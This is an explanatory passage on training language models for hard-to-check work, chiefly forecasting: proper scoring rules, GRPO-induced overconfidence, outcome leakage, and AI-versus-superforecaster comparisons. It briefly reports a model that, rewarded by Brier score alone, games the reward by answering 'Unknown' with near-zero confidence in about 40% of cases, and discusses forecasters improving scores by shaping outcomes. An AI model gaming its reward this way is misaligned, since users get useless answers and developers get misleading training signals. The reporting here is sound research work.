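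### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Judges and rubrics would matter less if training on mathematics and code also made models better at giving advice and writing novels. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, discussed this possibility with Patel in February 2026. He was about 90% confident that within ten years AI would be what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. His main remaining doubt about the technology was over tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, discovering something like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was almost certain that models would learn these too.

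One of Amodei's reasons was that he already saw substantial transfer from tasks that people can verify to tasks that they can't. Another was that early language models, trained on narrow collections of text, generalised poorly until developers began training them on much of the web. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as developers extend it from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks.

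The comparison with pretraining only partly holds. Web text includes novels, medical advice and research plans, so pretraining covered those subjects directly. Checkable tasks, however varied, would still leave out whatever makes other tasks hard to check. Training on code might teach a model to keep track of details over a long work, which would help it write a novel with a consistent plot, but no test suite would reward it for making the plot worth reading.

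There is some evidence that what a model learns from checkable answers transfers to similar tasks. When Tang and colleagues trained a model only on answers that their program could check, it also improved on mathematics problems whose answers the program couldn't check. Both sets of problems came from the same collection and probably required much the same reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's skill at olympiad mathematics did not make it good at general requests.

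Research is a useful test because it combines engineering, which is often checkable, with decisions about what is worth trying and what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

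This suggests that engineering skill alone does not make an agent a good researcher. But two cases are few, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach to the question. Reviewers also reject a lot of research by people. The study cannot show how much the training on checkable tasks transferred, because agents without it might have done even worse. A more direct test would train two copies of a model, only one of them with extra mathematics and code, then ask experts to compare their research plans without knowing which copy wrote which.

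## Forecasting: a right answer that arrives late

Some answers that nobody can check today will be easy to check later. On Thursday, neither a rubric nor a model judge can establish whether it will rain on Saturday, but by Sunday a rain gauge will show it. The same is true of elections, football matches and interest rates. A forecaster can therefore learn from outcomes instead of a grader's opinion. But each question has only one outcome, which may take months or years to arrive and doesn't show whether the forecast was sound. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, she may have misjudged the chance, or this may have been one of the three days in ten that she expected to be dry.

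### Scoring a probability

In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a score for such forecasts in a weather journal. For one forecast it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability she gave, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Her forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out.

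If the true chance of rain is q, the score she can expect is

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her forecast affects only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals q. With a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, 60% scores 0.22, and 50% and 90% both score 0.25. She therefore does best by stating the probability she believes. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper". A training program can use one to reward honest probabilities from yes-or-no outcomes alone, even though nobody learns the true probability.

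Similar-looking rules can lack this property. If the score were simply the distance between forecast and outcome, her average penalty would be 0.42 for forecasting 70% and only 0.30 for forecasting 100%, so she would do best to claim certainty. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on how sure the forecaster was, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained on it will be overconfident.

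An honest forecast scores better only on average. When the chance of rain is 70%, three days in ten stay dry, and on those days a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 while the more accurate 70% scores 0.49 (lower is better). Over many days the 70% forecast is better by only 0.01 per question, and it takes about 340 independent questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) argues that models can also learn different things from different proper rules. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. The logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at −4.6 and −6.9. It also makes a forecast of exactly 0 infinitely bad if the event happens, so developers usually set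 a minimum probability. *AlphaBet* (2026) notes that the score is no longer exactly proper with such a minimum.

### Training on questions that have already resolved

Waiting for each outcome would make training very slow. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) avoided the wait by using past questions. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model already trained on examples from DeepSeek-R1, and took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open, showed the model news headlines from before that date, and asked for a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score. In a second set of experiments, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

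Ordinary GRPO made the model wildly overconfident. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, one version called it extremely unlikely and answered 0.000. Turtel and colleagues blame the step that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A small example shows why. Suppose the model makes four forecasts for a day with a true 70% chance of rain:

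| Forecast | Advantage if it rains | Advantage if it stays dry | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.12 | +0.23 | −0.0175 | −0.64 |
| 60% | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.0125 | −0.09 |
| 70% | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.0225 | +0.28 |
| 90% | +0.12 | −0.33 | −0.0175 | +0.46 |

Without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the 70% forecast has the highest average advantage, as it should. The 90% forecast gains a little on the many wet days and loses a lot on the few dry ones. But rewards vary more on dry days, so the division shrinks the large penalty that should have discouraged the 90% forecast. As a result, training no longer maximizes the average score, even though the score is still proper.

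Turtel and colleagues tried GRPO without the division, and also ReMax, a method that subtracts a learned estimate of the reward and doesn't divide either. The share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell from 39.3% with ordinary GRPO to 7.9% without the division. The model then began to mix Chinese with English and write gibberish, so for the larger runs they added penalties for both and for answers without an explanation.

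They tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The calibration error in the table comes from sorting the forecasts into ten equal groups and comparing the average forecast in each group with the share of events that happened:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
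| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The training clearly improved the model, but its lead over o1, a much larger model, is less certain. ReMax's lead was small but statistically significant, and the other method's was not significant. The ReMax model trained on only the 10,000 market questions scored 0.199, so much of the final lead may come from the extra questions and from combining seven forecasts. The market, which pools the judgement of people with money at stake, remained far ahead of every model.

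In a simulation, the ReMax forecasts still earned $52 on bets that cost $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions with market probabilities between 40% and 60%. Where market odds strongly favored one outcome, betting against them worked no better than chance. A forecaster can thus be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that market prices don't reflect.

### When the answer leaks

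Training and testing a model on past questions works only if the model has no access to the outcomes when it forecasts. A misdated news article could reveal the outcome, so Turtel and colleagues used another model, o3, to look for such articles and dropped the affected test questions. They also tested only on forecasts dated after the last outcome in the training data. They trained the model on each question once, in date order, because repeated passes had led it to memorize outcomes instead of learning to forecast.

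The choice of questions can also leak information. Suppose that in March people start betting on whether a minister will resign before December, and in June a researcher collects all resolved questions. This question is included only if the minister has already resigned, because otherwise it is still open. Every question of this kind in the collection then has the answer "yes", and a model that always predicted resignation would appear to forecast them perfectly. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

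What a model learned in pretraining is harder to control. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes developers who wipe a system's memory and run it again on the same past question. This can remove notes from an earlier run, but not what the underlying model already knows. Asking the model to ignore that knowledge doesn't help much either. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of studies by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models only pretended not to know the answer. It also casts doubt on several claims of superhuman forecasting because they rest on past questions, and one of those claims failed to hold up on a different set.

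### Later training methods

Turtel and colleagues gave their model a fixed set of headlines, so it never learned to look for evidence. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents to search for information about questions that are still open and rewards them once the outcome is known. This rules out leaked answers but brings back the delay. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays past events with a fixed collection of documents, so an agent can practise searching without the wait. *AlphaBet* scores an agent's forecasts on a series of dates before the event, and proves that reporting honest probabilities remains the best strategy under a proper score. This gives an agent more scores per question, but they all depend on the same outcome.

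A proper score doesn't make a model look for good answers. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions without fixed options, such as who will win an election. The model had to give an answer and state its confidence in it. When rewarded by the Brier score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. These answers were honest but useless, and a correct guess at low confidence would have earned the model little more. When the researchers added a reward for being correct, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and both accuracy and the Brier score improved.

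Human forecasts can also show how probabilities vary across questions that a model can't tell apart, which outcomes alone can't. Suppose half of these questions have a 10% chance of "yes" and the other half have a 90% chance. About half of the outcomes will be "yes", just as if every question had a 50% chance. One outcome per question can't distinguish this mix from a uniform 50%, but a collection of human forecasts near 10% and 90% can. In a toy experiment of this sort, *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that training on outcomes alone did not recover the spread of probabilities, while adding human forecasts approximately recovered it.

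A simpler method may provide some of the benefit of this training with fewer resources. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple statistical correction, fitted to a system's past forecasts, improved the Brier score of Metaculus's bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Turtel and colleagues' training improved their model's score by 0.025. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different questions and systems. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls for a direct comparison with equal data and computing.

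### AI and human forecasters in 2026

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 (lower is better) on the ForecastBench benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, scored 0.081. By July 2026, the institute could no longer find a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and several AI systems, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute acknowledges that this comparison relies on extrapolating from human forecasts made in 2024.

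Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point is fair. *Not So Fast* also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown. A system that copies prices relies on the people who set them. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculates that by August 11, 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price it received. This result is therefore not evidence that people are better forecasters than models.

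On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants answered questions on subjects such as oil prices and a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang of Texas, who built the winning system, says he spent less than 150 hours on it. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI companies that compete, likens such tournaments to exhibition matches. In Metaculus's comparisons up to May 2026, its professional forecasters had always beaten the bots.

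AI systems are now at least close to the best human forecasters on short-term questions. This is weak evidence for training on outcomes, because most of the leading systems are general language models with added tools for search and for combining forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that the choice of underlying model mattered most in its early tournaments. Training on resolved questions brought smaller models close to the previous generation of leading ones. In one experiment by the start-up Mantic, a model trained this way matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro on past questions.

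### When people can learn to predict

People also struggle to learn from late and ambiguous outcomes. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

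Weather forecasters meet both conditions for much of their work. Someone who predicts the next day's rain every day sees about 3,650 outcomes in ten years. Forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail, which they see less often. An expert who predicts where a country will be in ten years gets one outcome in that time, and by then she may remember her forecast as vaguer or wiser than it was. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, experienced political experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

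Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. They argue that no one could have foreseen the twentieth century, since it depended on whether the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male. But the experts Tetlock studied also lacked good feedback, so we can't tell from their failure whether history's complexity or the lack of feedback was to blame. Skill does help over shorter periods. Hindustan Times cites research in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

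An expert's confidence doesn't reveal whether she has met these conditions. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt sure of each one. A model trained with the Brier score has an advantage because the reward applies directly to its stated confidence.

### What more computation can offset

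Replaying past questions greatly reduces the delay. A model can work through ten years of monthly forecasts in days, which gives it the practice that Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires. The method works less well for long-term forecasts, where the delay is longest. To replay a ten-year forecast from 2016, a developer needs a model trained on nothing written after 2016, but most current models' training data covers the decade that followed.

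Computation can also find weak patterns and apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with statistical methods, mostly in medicine and psychology. The statistical methods did better in about half of the studies, and people did better in only eight. But some events can't be predicted with any amount of computation. Weather forecasts, for example, become no better than chance after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic.

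Rare events are even harder. A model can make a thousand attempts at one question, but the same outcome scores them all. Generating more questions helps only if their outcomes are reasonably independent, and a hundred questions about one election may all depend on the same few thousand votes. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a certain kind of bank has a 1% or a 2% chance of failing each year. If she watches 100 such banks for a year and the true risk is 1%, she has a 26% chance of seeing two or more failures. She needs data from more banks or more years, which a faster computer can't provide.

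### The physician who spread typhoid

Feedback can be quick, plentiful and accurate and still teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell a case from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who called such settings "wicked environments". An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues, and when many fell ill, he took this as confirmation. But he was spreading the disease himself, because he didn't wash his hands between patients.

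The Brier score would not have corrected him. Suppose three in ten of these patients would have developed typhoid anyway, and his examination raised this to nine in ten. His forecast of 90% would then score 0.09 on average, better than the 0.45 for a forecast of 30%, which would have been right if he had stayed away. A forecaster who can influence events can improve her score by making them more predictable, because the term q(1 − q) shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. Here the best possible average score improves from 0.21 to 0.09 as more patients fall ill.

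A model trained on resolved questions avoids this problem during training because it can't affect their outcomes, but the problem may arise once people act on its forecasts. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a start-up's founder said that customers already used its forecasts in trading decisions. A trusted forecast that a bank will fail could start the withdrawals that make it fail. Past questions also show only what followed the decisions people made, while someone choosing between policies needs to know what each would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

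More records from the same ward would only have made the physician more confident, however carefully he or a computer analysed them. To discover his mistake, he would have had to make his predictions and then leave a random selection of those patients unexamined.
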